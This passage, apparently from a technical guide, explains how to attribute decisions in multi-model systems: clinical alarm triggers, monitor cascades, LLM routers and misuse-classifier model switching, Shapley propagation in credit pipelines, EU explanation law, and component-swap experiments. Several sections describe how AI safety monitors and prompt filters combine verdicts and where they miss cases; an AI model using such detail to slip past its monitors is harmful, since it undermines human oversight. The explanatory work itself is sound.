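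An explanation of a NEWS2 alarm has to say which of the two triggers set it off, because they provide very different evidence. In *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) took each patient's first score of the day at a Birmingham hospital and checked whether the patient died or went to intensive care within 24 hours. The following rates are calculated from their counts.

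| First score of the day | Scores | Deaths or intensive care | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 13,793 | 268 | 1.9% |
| Total below 5, with a single 3 | 8,040 | 20 | 0.25% |
| Neither | 236,845 | 292 | 0.12% |

A patient who met only the single-3 trigger was about twice as likely to deteriorate as one who met neither trigger, but far less likely than one with a total of 5. The data come from one hospital, which still used an older score for its actual alarms.

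Other rules add up evidence over time. OpenAI applies safeguards to API customers when suspicious cybersecurity activity across their traffic exceeds a threshold. According to OpenAI's help page, both the request and recent account activity can affect whether a user sees a message about extra safety checks. In such cases, an explanation of the latest request alone would leave out most of the cause.

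Some systems raise a flag because their monitors disagree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) has five language-model agents judge each post, then measures how many share the majority verdict and how similar their written reasons are. It counts the agents as agreeing if at least four give the same verdict. When a system sends a post to a human because of such a measure, the correct explanation is that the agents disagreed. Telling the post's author that the system found it harmful would be wrong.

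Even an outsider who has every model's verdict cannot fully explain the combined decision if the rule for combining the verdicts is secret. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses several evaluator models to decide whether a language model's answer violates the benchmark's standards. MLCommons keeps its combining rule confidential so that developers cannot use it to get a perfect score. It does disclose that it chose the rule to miss as few violations as possible and to give repeatable results, which suggests that the rule favours flagging answers.

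### Monitors that never ran

If an early monitor in a cascade closes a case, the later ones never run. Listing them in the log as "no alarm" makes it look as if they checked the case and found it safe.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows that testing in sequence can give exactly the same decisions as running every test. If a person counts as positive only when all tests are positive, a negative first test makes the second unnecessary. Suppose 10,000 people, 500 of them infected, take a test that is right for 95% of infected people and 95% of healthy ones. The 950 people who test positive take a second test, and the other 9,050 are cleared, including 25 who are infected. Running both tests on everyone would also clear those 25, but their records would include a second result, which might be positive.

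A later monitor's output would matter most when that monitor makes different mistakes from the earlier one. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a three-stage filter for prompts: a list of suspicious text patterns, a small classifier and a larger model. Each stage blocks the prompt, allows it or passes it on. The two families of classifier that the paper compared shared only 23% of their errors, so the larger model might well have caught a harmful prompt that the small one allowed.

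The threshold for passing a case on may also depend on how much the next model can examine. In *Escalate or Close* (2026), a fast model closes web requests as harmless, reports them as attacks, or sends them to a slower model. The operator limits how much harmless traffic the slower model has to examine, so a request that the fast model closes might have been passed on if the limit were higher. An accurate explanation would include the score, the threshold, and the fact that capacity helped determine the threshold.

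Saving money this way can lead to missed cases. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested cheap first-stage detectors on 2,364 web pages, some of which had pop-ups or other overlays covering their content. Halving the number of pages sent to the main model kept about a third of the true overlays from reaching it. The paper recommends running the main model on every page when a miss would have serious consequences.

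When a monitor starts but fails to return a score, how the program handles the missing score can decide whether it raises an alarm. Suppose the third fraud monitor times out after the other two each return 0.5. A program that records the missing score as 0 gets an average of 0.33 and raises no alarm, while one that averages only the two available scores gets 0.5 and raises one. If the third monitor had finished, the average could have been anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67, so a correct explanation has to state how the program handled the missing score.

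*HydroJEV* (2026), which checks water-network data for cyberattacks and faults, handles failures more safely by never counting a failed call as benign. Its fast screen can settle a case only as benign, and in a stricter version, a benign verdict stands only if a second method agrees. Every attack verdict therefore comes from a later judge, and an operator explaining one should use that judge's evidence, regardless of the screen's output.

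### Alarms that did not sound

People often ask for an explanation after something has gone wrong without an alarm. The analyst can work through four steps.

1. Record whether each monitor ran, failed or never started.
2. Compare the score of each monitor that ran with its threshold.
3. Apply the rule and find the smallest change that would have raised the alarm.
4. Find out how often the system stays silent when it should not.

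The first three steps locate the cause. If the scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 under the averaging rule, one monitor detected the problem, but the two low scores pulled the average down too far to raise an alarm. If all three scores are 0.1, every monitor missed it, and a different rule would have helped only with a much lower threshold. In a cascade, the analyst can run the later monitor on the closed case. If it flags the case, the early stage caused the miss. Otherwise, passing the case on would not have helped. *Escalate or Close* allows for this possibility by treating escalation as only an upper limit on what the system detects.

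The fourth step shows how much reassurance the absence of an alarm gives. In the Birmingham data, only 0.12% of the day's first scores with neither trigger came before a death or a move to intensive care, so a patient who set off no alarm was unlikely to deteriorate that day. But these scores accounted for 292 of the 580 such events.

Operators often lack the data for this step because they check only the cases their system flags. Fanshawe and colleagues call this partial verification and warn that accuracy figures from such data are biased unless the analyst corrects for it. One remedy is to also check a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm. If a sample of 300 contains no harmful cases, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all cases without an alarm are harmful.

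### Routers

When a router picks the model that answers, the choice of model and the answer itself need separate explanations. The model that answered can at best explain the answer. It normally receives the conversation without the router's scores, so any reason it gives for being chosen is a guess.

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes between routers that choose a model using only the request and routers that first get a response and then judge its quality or the model's confidence. When a router of the second kind rejects a response, a full explanation of its choice includes that response, which the user never sees.

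OpenAI introduced routing to a very large audience with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent. Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Many people blamed the router when answers disappointed them.

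OpenAI's list describes how the router works in general, but a user who gets a poor answer doesn't know which factor determined the routing in that case. The user can test one factor by repeating the question with an explicit request to think hard. Because answers vary from run to run, a single better answer is weak evidence that routing caused the poor one. OpenAI also said it kept training the router on signals such as users switching models, so the same question might go to a different model a month later.

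In September 2025 OpenAI added another reason for switching models. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models. After users reacted strongly, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system chooses a model for each message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users can therefore learn which model wrote a message, but they have to ask about each message separately, and the model's name does not explain why the system switched.

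### The safeguards of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that check for misuse. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead when the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train another). Anthropic said that it would tell users each time this happened and that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also warned that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests, and it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 as a precaution. The correct explanation of a switch is therefore that the request resembled a restricted topic, which is weak evidence that the user intended harm.

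The day after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had walked back a policy that covertly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research. While that policy applied, a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model or the policy was responsible. Under the current rules, set out in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, some requests about developing frontier language models switch the conversation to another model. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered.

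OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company's coding tool, Codex, may switch to GPT-5.2 for requests that resemble risky cybersecurity work. At the time of writing, only an early test version of one Codex program told users when this happened, and OpenAI expected to add the message to the others within days.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents for developers what the system records each time it switches models: the model that declined, the model that took over and the policy category, such as cybersecurity, which can be empty. The record does not include the classifier's score, its threshold or the passage that triggered it. An explanation that seems obvious from the record can still be wrong.

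- The user may not have written the text that triggered the switch. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories.
- The cause may lie in an earlier message. After a switch, the system can send later requests in the conversation directly to the replacement model for about an hour. The usual marker of a switch is missing from those answers, because no model declined them, so the developer has to look at the list of attempts.
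- Two models may have written one answer. If a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer that the user is watching appear, the replacement continues from the text already written.
- A refusal may result from a lack of capacity. If the replacement model is overloaded, the system returns the original refusal, although the same request might have received an answer an hour later.

A refusal can come from the main model as well as from a classifier. Anthropic notes that both carry the same stop reason, and that the category shows which classifier acted. An explanation based only on the stop reason would therefore fail to distinguish the main model's decision from a classifier's.

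### Routers built to give reasons

Designers can make routing easier to explain by recording the numbers behind each choice. Okamoto, Erol and Riedl (2026), in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows*, built a router called Topaz that scores every model for every task and picks the highest:

$$q\,\max(1-c,\,0.01)\cdot \text{Match} \;-\; c\,\max(1-q,\,0.01)\cdot \text{Cost}$$

Match estimates how well the model's skills fit the task, and Cost is the model's relative price from 0 to 1. The developer sets c, which is how much to prioritize saving money in general. A language model estimates q, the importance of quality for the task, and the developer can change it.

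In a customer support example, Topaz assigned refund calculations to Gemini 3 Pro when the cost setting c was 0 or 0.5, and to the much cheaper Mistral Small 3.1 when c was 1. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.999 for mathematical skill and Mistral Small 3.1 scored 0.506. If q were 0.8, quality would have four times the weight of cost at c = 0.5, while cost would have 25 times the weight of quality at c = 1. If the cheaper model then got a refund wrong, a reader might find the arithmetic mistake in the model's own account of the calculation, but would need the router's log to see that the company's cost setting had sent the task to a model with weak mathematical skill.

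Topaz also uses a language model to summarize the log in prose, but the log is better evidence. Topaz chose Gemini for technical diagnosis even at c = 1. The summary attributes this choice to Gemini's reasoning and tool use. Under the formula, the developer's setting of q = 1 for that task also mattered, because it cut the weight on cost to 0.01, the same as the weight on quality. Okamoto and colleagues add that Topaz explains only the choice of model, not what the model then does.

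*Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that chooses among 16 models to answer software questions. The router first predicts readable features of the question, such as its programming language and difficulty, and then chooses a model from those features alone, so the features are the reasons for its choice. An analyst can edit a feature and see whether the choice changes. Changing the programming language raised the probability of choosing the best models for the new language by 37 percentage points. The router was as accurate as comparable routers without readable features.

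These reasons are incomplete. They show that the router treated a question as difficult, but not why. A wrong prediction of difficulty also leads to a wrong choice, and accuracy rose by about four percentage points when the researchers replaced the predicted difficulty with the true value. They define difficulty as the share of models that fail on a question, so "this question was difficult" mostly means that the router predicted many models would get it wrong.

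A log of the reasons for a routing choice cannot show whether that choice affected the answer. To find out, the analyst has to send the same request to the model the router did not choose, several times if its answers vary. If both models make the same mistake, a different routing choice would not have prevented it.

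## Tracing a pipeline's decision back to its original inputs

In a pipeline, each model's output feeds the next model. A bank that explains only its own lending model may correctly report that the applicant's credit score and fraud score counted most. The applicant learns little from this, because other firms calculated both scores from data that the bank may never have seen.

Chen and colleagues note that scores of this kind exist for nearly every American consumer, and that many newer ones fall outside US laws on credit reporting and equal credit opportunity. If a score relies on data that correlate with race, it can make a loan decision discriminatory even though the bank's explanation shows only the score. Their method, Generalized DeepSHAP (G-DeepSHAP), passes attributions back through the scores to the data used to compute them.

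### Passing attributions back

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 40 points and a comparison customer, the baseline, 70. The model uses income and a credit score, which is 620 for the applicant and 700 for the baseline. A credit agency calculates the credit score from missed payments and the age of the oldest account.

1. Explain the last model. The applicant has 30 points fewer than the baseline, and the bank attributes −24 to the credit score and −6 to income.
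2. Divide the score's attribution by the change in the score. The applicant's score is 80 lower, so each score point is worth −24/−80 = 0.3 bank points.
3. Explain the agency's model against the same baseline. The agency attributes −100 score points to missed payments and +20 to an older account, which add up to −80.
4. Multiply by 0.3 to convert these into bank points: −30 for missed payments and +6 for the older account.
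5. If there are earlier models, repeat until only original inputs remain.
6. Do the same with other baseline customers and average the results.

For this baseline, the attributions are −30, +6 and −6 for income, which add up to the full difference of −30. If both firms use the same input, as in the change-of-address case, its attribution is the sum of its shares from the two routes.

In general, let h₁ to hₖ be the stages in order, and let fᵢ be the output after the first i stages. Write xᵉ for the case to explain and xᵇ for one baseline. The recursion starts at the last stage and works back:

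$$\psi^k = \hat{\phi}(h_k, x^e, x^b)$$

$$\psi^i = \hat{\phi}(h_i, x^e, x^b)\,\Bigl(\psi^{i+1} \oslash \bigl(f_i(x^e) - f_i(x^b)\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad i = k-1, \dots, 1$$

Here φ̂ is a table of attributions for one stage, with a row for each input and a column for each output. The symbol ⊘ means entry-by-entry division, with the result set to 0 wherever the change is 0. The last vector, ψ¹, holds the attributions of the original inputs.

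Each step back through the pipeline splits the attributions from the step before without changing their sum. Each column of φ̂ sums to the change in one output, so dividing the column by that change and multiplying it by the output's attribution makes it sum to that attribution. An output that does not change has an attribution of 0, so setting its multiplier to 0 does not change the total.

Averaging over a set D of baselines gives the final values:

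$$\phi(x^e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x^b \in D} \phi(x^e, x^b)$$

The averaged attributions add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction for the baselines. The analyst has to compare the applicant with each baseline customer separately and then average the attributions, rather than compare the applicant with an average customer. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, the applicant has (1, 1), and two baseline customers have (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each input gets an attribution of 1 in one comparison and 0 in the other, so each averages 1/2. Comparing the applicant with the average customer, (1/2, 1/2), would give each input 3/8.

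Each stage can use its own attribution method, as long as the shares add up to the change in that stage's output. Chen and colleagues use TreeSHAP for decision trees, DeepLIFT for neural networks and exact Shapley values for linear models. Propagation takes much less computation than exact end-to-end Shapley values because it explains each model only once per baseline. With 22 inputs, computing the exact values by testing every subset would take about four million runs of the pipeline per baseline.

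### The home-loan pipeline

Chen and colleagues tested the method on data about home equity credit lines. They removed an outside risk score because it was opaque, and divided the other 22 inputs among three simulated firms. A fraud model (boosted decision trees) and a credit model (a neural network) each produced a score. The bank's model, also boosted trees, combined the two scores with the bank's own data to predict whether a customer would repay reliably. Given one reliable and one unreliable customer, the pipeline ranked the reliable one higher about 68% of the time.

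An explanation of the bank's model alone ranked the fraud and credit scores among the most important inputs. Propagation showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on months since the last late payment.

The direction of the second effect is odd because a low number of months counted in the applicant's favour. This is probably because the dataset uses negative codes for applicants with no late payments, so the lowest values belong to people with clean records. If so, a bank that repeated the attribution literally would tell applicants that a recent late payment had helped them. An explanation based on the original inputs therefore also needs to account for how those inputs are coded.

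The researchers checked the attributions for 1,000 applicants, using 100 baselines. For each applicant, they took the five inputs with the largest positive attributions, replaced them with baseline values, and measured how far the prediction fell. They then did the same with the five most negative inputs, which should make the prediction rise. G-DeepSHAP performed about as well as KernelSHAP and IME, two methods that estimate Shapley values by sampling runs of the whole pipeline, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It was also about ten times as fast as LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, and did much better on the test. In another experiment, a neural network extracted features from pictures of digits and boosted trees classified them. There, G-DeepSHAP matched IME and beat KernelSHAP and LIME.

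This is good evidence that the method finds important inputs quickly, but weaker evidence that the sizes of the shares are right, because the test mainly checks how the inputs are ranked. The simulated pipeline was also simpler than a real one, because each input went to only one firm. In a real pipeline, a missed payment might affect the fraud score, the credit score and the bank's own model.

### When the firms keep their models private

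The same steps work when three firms own the three models, and no firm has to share its model with the others. The bank explains its own model and sends each score's attribution to the firm that produced the score. That firm passes the attribution back to its model's inputs and returns the results to the bank, which gives them to the applicant.

The firms must use the same baseline customers, so each needs data on those people and a way to match its records to the others'. The bank also has to send a separate attribution for each baseline, because the multiplier varies by baseline. The agency can average the results before replying, so the bank needs to receive only one number per input.

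The bank can check that the returned numbers add up to the average attribution it sent, but it cannot check how the agency divided that amount among its inputs. An agency that moved ten points from "postcode" to "missed payments" would pass the check. The exchange can also reveal part of the agency's model. If the agency uses a linear scorecard, anyone with enough applicants' data and attributions can work out the weights.

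Chen and colleagues argue that methods such as KernelSHAP cannot be used here because they need access to every model. However, an agency could provide that access without sharing a copy of its model, by calculating scores for altered versions of an applicant's data and sending back only the scores. This would take few queries with a handful of inputs and would allow exact end-to-end values, but with 22 inputs it would take many queries, and the scores would gradually reveal how the model works.

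### Where propagation goes wrong

Suppose an agency's score is 2a + b and a bank approves anyone with a score of at least 2. An applicant has a = b = 1, and both inputs are 0 at the baseline. The score rises from 0 to 3, with 2 points from a and 1 from b. The decision changes from refusal (0) to approval (1), so each score point receives 1/3 of the credit, and propagation gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b.

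The end-to-end Shapley values are 1 for a and 0 for b. With a alone, the score is 2 and the bank approves. With b alone, the score is 1 and the bank refuses. Adding b to a doesn't change the decision either, so b has no effect on the decision in any combination, yet propagation gives it a third of the credit.

The error comes from dividing the change in the decision evenly among all three score points. That would be right if the chance of approval rose steadily with the score, but the whole change happens when the score reaches 2. Propagation gives the same answer wherever the cut-off lies.

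| Score needed for approval | Propagated shares of a and b | End-to-end Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The mistake could waste an applicant's time and money. Suppose the bank has refused an applicant with a = b = 0, and we compare this person with an approved customer who has a = b = 1. Propagation attributes a third of the refusal to b. If the applicant then improves b, the score rises only to 1 and the bank refuses again, even though improving a instead would have been enough.

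A bank can reduce the problem by propagating its predicted risk instead of its yes-or-no decision, as Chen and colleagues did in the home-loan test. The shares then explain the predicted risk, not the refusal. Some error remains because boosted trees are also built from thresholds.

Propagation errors are larger when changes to a score nearly cancel. Suppose one input raises a score by 5, another lowers it by 4.99, and the net rise of 0.01 is just enough for approval. The multiplier is 1/0.01, or 100, so propagation gives the two inputs values of 500 and −499. These correctly add up to 1, but the end-to-end values are 1 and 0.

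Chen and colleagues state that propagation is exact when every model is linear, but it can be wrong when the changes in two inputs cancel exactly. For example, if the score is a − b and the bank uses it unchanged, the score stays at 0 when a and b both rise from 0 to 1. The rule for zero changes then gives each input 0, although the correct values are +1 and −1. Exact cancellation is rare for amounts of money and common for yes-or-no inputs.

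Propagation can also assign the wrong shares when an input reaches the bank by two routes. Suppose a fraud check returns 1 if a is 1, a credit check returns 1 if either a or b is 1, and the bank approves only if both checks return 1. Approval then depends only on a, so for an applicant with a = b = 1 and a baseline of 0, the end-to-end values are again 1 for a and 0 for b. Propagation first gives each check 1/2. It then divides the credit check's half equally between a and b, which leaves a with 3/4 and b with 1/4. The method treats the two checks as if they could change independently, although both depend on a. This error could not appear in the home-loan test because the simulated firms had no inputs in common.

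Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased and does not guarantee implementation invariance, the property that two systems with identical outputs always get identical attributions. For example, if the bank wrote the rule with a cut-off of 2 as a single model and computed exact Shapley values, a and b would get 1 and 0. Splitting the rule between an agency and the bank changes the shares to 2/3 and 1/3, although every applicant gets the same decision.

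"Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values" recommends G-DeepSHAP for debugging and for finding patterns that deserve further study. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends exact methods run to completion, or models that people can understand directly. It makes an exception for credit scores owned by separate firms, where it describes both alternatives as infeasible. That is a reason to use G-DeepSHAP as a first step, but a loan refusal is still a high-stakes decision, so a bank should at least test the main reasons it gives by changing those inputs and running both models again. Even if G-DeepSHAP correctly measured each input's share of the decision, this would not show which firm's model was at fault. Finding that out requires replacing a model and checking whether the result improves.

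### Choosing the baseline customers

A single baseline can completely hide an input's contribution. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, comparing photographs with an all-black image gave dark pixels very little attribution, even where they mattered. Comparing the same photographs with 1,000 random training images gave dark pixels much more. Likewise, if the only baseline customer in a credit model has no missed payments, an applicant's clean record gets no attribution. The researchers found that 1,000 baselines gave consistent attributions, and they advise repeating the calculation with different samples to check that the results hold.

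They also suggest grouping people by characteristics they cannot change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with others in the same group. In their mortality data, this was better than comparing with the general population at identifying the inputs that distinguished older men from one another.

In lending, the suggestion can hide discrimination. If a bank compares women only with women, sex gets an attribution of 0 for every applicant, even if the model takes points off for being a woman. An auditor looking for discrimination needs baselines that include both sexes, but the narrower comparison may be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to improve.

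Whatever the group, the calculation mixes some of the applicant's values with some of a baseline customer's, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) warns that ordinary Shapley values can be counterintuitive when inputs depend on one another, and proposes using knowledge of what causes what. Chen and colleagues reply that this knowledge is usually missing or takes considerable expertise to get. They chose their approach partly because it gives no credit to inputs a model never uses, which makes it better suited to finding faults in the model.

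### What EU law requires of a credit score

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treated the score from the credit agency SCHUFA as a decision in itself, which allowed loan applicants to demand this information from the agency as well as from the lender.

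The ruling also limits when an agency may produce such a score. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

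All this applies when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. An attribution for one applicant is poor evidence of that, because it depends on the baseline and on how far the applicant's score is from it. An analyst who has to decide whether the score plays that role should look instead at how often lenders refuse applicants with low scores, as the German court did in the SCHUFA case.

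The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed indicated very good credit standing.

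The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The firm must give this explanation even if the system is complex. The Court added that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough.

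That is a counterfactual explanation, which propagated shares do not provide. In the example with the score 2a + b, an applicant who hears "two-thirds a, one-third b" cannot tell that losing b would have made no difference. However, the Court was discussing the credit assessment, not the operator's final decision. To tell CK what would have secured the phone contract, someone would also have to run the changed data through the operator's rule. Either the agency would need the operator's cut-off, or the operator would need the agency to recalculate the score.

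The mismatch in CK's case also shows that an agency may hold more than one score for the same person. The Court held that if Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it made for the operator, CK could obtain it through her right to access her own data. The firm would also have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her. Anyone checking an explanation of a scored decision should therefore first confirm that it concerns the score the lender received.

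CK wanted to verify the explanation too. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule over about a year. The firm objected that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled out a blanket exemption for trade secrets, like the one in Austrian law. A firm that wants to withhold such information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure could help when a bank cannot check how an agency divided an attribution, since an authority or court could examine the agency's calculation without publishing the model.

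### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires the deployer, the firm that uses an AI system, to explain certain decisions. In a loan case, the deployer is the bank. *Article 86*, as reprinted by RGPD, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

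The decision must be based on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Systems for detecting financial fraud are an exception, so in a pipeline like the home-loan example, the credit score would fall under the high-risk rules but the fraud score might not. The bank would presumably still have to mention the fraud score if it was a main element of the refusal.

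Article 86 can apply when a loan officer sees the score but makes a real choice, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. It should therefore matter most in cases that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not cover. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. An explanation such as "your credit score was too low" would rarely meet that standard.

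Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment does not postpone. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

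It is doubtful that a bank must already comply, because the provision that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in the postponed part. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new date, 2 December 2027, unless the design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this means that no bank owes an Article 86 explanation for an existing credit-scoring system before that date, and a bank that keeps an old system unchanged may not owe one afterwards either. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A person whom a private lender refuses today therefore has a stronger claim under the GDPR, which is against the agency if its score largely decided the matter.

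## Measuring a component's contribution by replacing it

To find out which model to repair, an analyst can replace a component, run the whole system again and see how the result changes. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the outcome to measure, such as whether an agent completes its task.
2. Choose a replacement. It can be a stronger model, a weaker one, or a person who corrects the component's output.
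3. Swap it in and rerun every component that comes after it.
4. Measure the change in the outcome over the same cases.
5. Repeat for the other components and then for combinations, because two replacements may help only when made together.

The replacement serves as the baseline, so an explanation has to name it.

### Repairing a captioning system by hand

A better component to swap in often does not exist yet. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) had people do its work instead. They studied the picture-captioning system that produced the caption about a blender on a cake. The system has a detector, a language model that never sees the picture, and a reranker that chooses the final caption.

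Crowdworkers corrected each component's output on 1,000 images, and the researchers passed the corrected output to the rest of the system. Crowdworkers also rated the final captions. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it at least 4 out of 5.

| Repaired component | What the workers did | Satisfactory captions | Cost of the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.8% | |
| Detector | added and removed objects and activities | 68.0% | $450 |
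| Language model | removed captions that were clumsy or made no sense | 59.3% | $900 |
| Reranker | chose the best of the top ten captions | 73.6% | $250 |
| All three | all of the above | 86.9% | $1,600 |

Rating the captions cost another $250. The experiment changed the priorities of the system's designers, who had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. The separate gains of 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points add up to 27.5, close to the 29.1 points gained by repairing all three components together. Nushi and colleagues don't report results for pairs of components, so only five of the eight combinations are known, too few to calculate Shapley values. They also give the gains as 18%, 3% and 27%, which are relative to the original 57.8% and easy to mistake for percentage points.

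Each figure measures the effect of one repair, and a different repair of the same component could give a different figure. Workers could delete the language model's captions but not write new ones, and they looked only at captions in the reranker's top ten. A better language model might therefore add much more than 1.5 points. The reranker's figure is probably too high, because crowdworkers chose captions that other crowdworkers then rated. It is also limited by the captions available, since most workers found no suitable caption among the ten for 19.2% of the images.

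### When a repair makes the result worse

For one picture of a teddy bear, the detector listed "teddy", "computer", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and "glasses", and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the picture contained no computer. After workers removed "computer" and the confidence in the other five words rose to 1, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. There was no person in the picture either, so improving the detector's output had made the caption worse.

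Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and added a person to wear them. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the higher confidence in "glasses", up from 0.63, made the system choose a sentence that mentioned them. The repair changed two things at once, so it can't show which explanation is right. Removing "computer" without changing the other scores would test whether the higher confidence affected the choice of sentence.

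Similar effects may explain why correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The language model sometimes wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office" when it was given the right activities. The drop of 0.7 points on 1,000 images could also be chance.

Kästner and colleagues attribute both this problem and the difficulty of assigning blame to missing specifications. In their tax program, one component calculates income, another calculates deductions, and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the income component is at fault, and correcting it should never make a correct return wrong. Nobody can specify in this way which words a detector should list or which 500 captions a language model should write. Models may also learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs, so they can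 do worse when those mistakes are removed.

Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software often lacks complete specifications too, but programmers can usually agree on a specification when a dispute arises. With learned components, it may remain unclear which one is at fault, but experiments can still show which replacement would have improved the caption.

Nushi and colleagues left the later components unchanged after each repair. Retraining them on the better input seems an obvious remedy, but it does not always work. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a model better at its own task and a later model worse, even after the later model has been retrained. They split the error of a two-model system into three parts:

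$$\ell(w\circ v)-\ell(w^*)=\underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger\circ v)-\ell(w^*)}_{\text{upstream}}+\underbrace{\ell(w_H^\dagger\circ v)-\ell(w^\dagger\circ v)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\ell(w\circ v)-\ell(w_H^\dagger\circ v)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

Here ℓ is the average error, v is the first model and w is the second model as trained. The best possible solution is w*. The best second model for v's outputs is w†, and the best one of the type the developer uses is w†_H. Improving v can increase any of the three parts.

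- Upstream error rises if v discards something the second model needs. A model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start treating all dogs alike, which ruins a later model that identifies breeds.
- Approximation error rises if the second model is too simple to use the better input, for example because it can only separate two groups with a straight line.
- Estimation error rises if the second model would need more training examples to learn from the new input than the developer has.

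When several models feed a later one, improving one of them can also make their errors overlap more. Suppose three models vote on 100 cases, each is wrong on 20, and no two are wrong on the same case. The majority is then always right. If model A is replaced with one that is wrong on only 15 cases, but model B also gets those 15 wrong, the system's accuracy falls from 100% to 85%, even though model A's rises from 80% to 85%. Retraining the final rule doesn't help if it sees only the votes. When model C disagrees with the other two, C is right in 15 cases and wrong in 20, so following the majority is still best.

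### Swapping the modules of an agent

In *Who's the MVP?* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues present CapaBench, a benchmark that divides an agent into four modules. Planning splits the task into steps, reasoning works out what to do next, action issues the command, and reflection looks for the cause when something goes wrong. A small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, runs all four by default. The researchers replaced it with a test model in each of the 16 possible combinations of modules, measured the success rate for each combination, and used these rates to calculate each module's Shapley value.

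Each combination can run because a weaker model fills every gap. This avoids Zhu and colleagues' objection to deleting an agent's components. The Shapley values add up to the gain from replacing all four modules. The values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of nine test models, are below in percentage points.

| Task | Default → all four replaced | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
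| Online shopping | 26.3% → 32.4% | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 |
| Travel planning | 58.7% → 71.9% | 0.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | −0.6 |
| Ticket ordering | 19.9% → 62.9% | 0.3 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | 18.0% → 83.4% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
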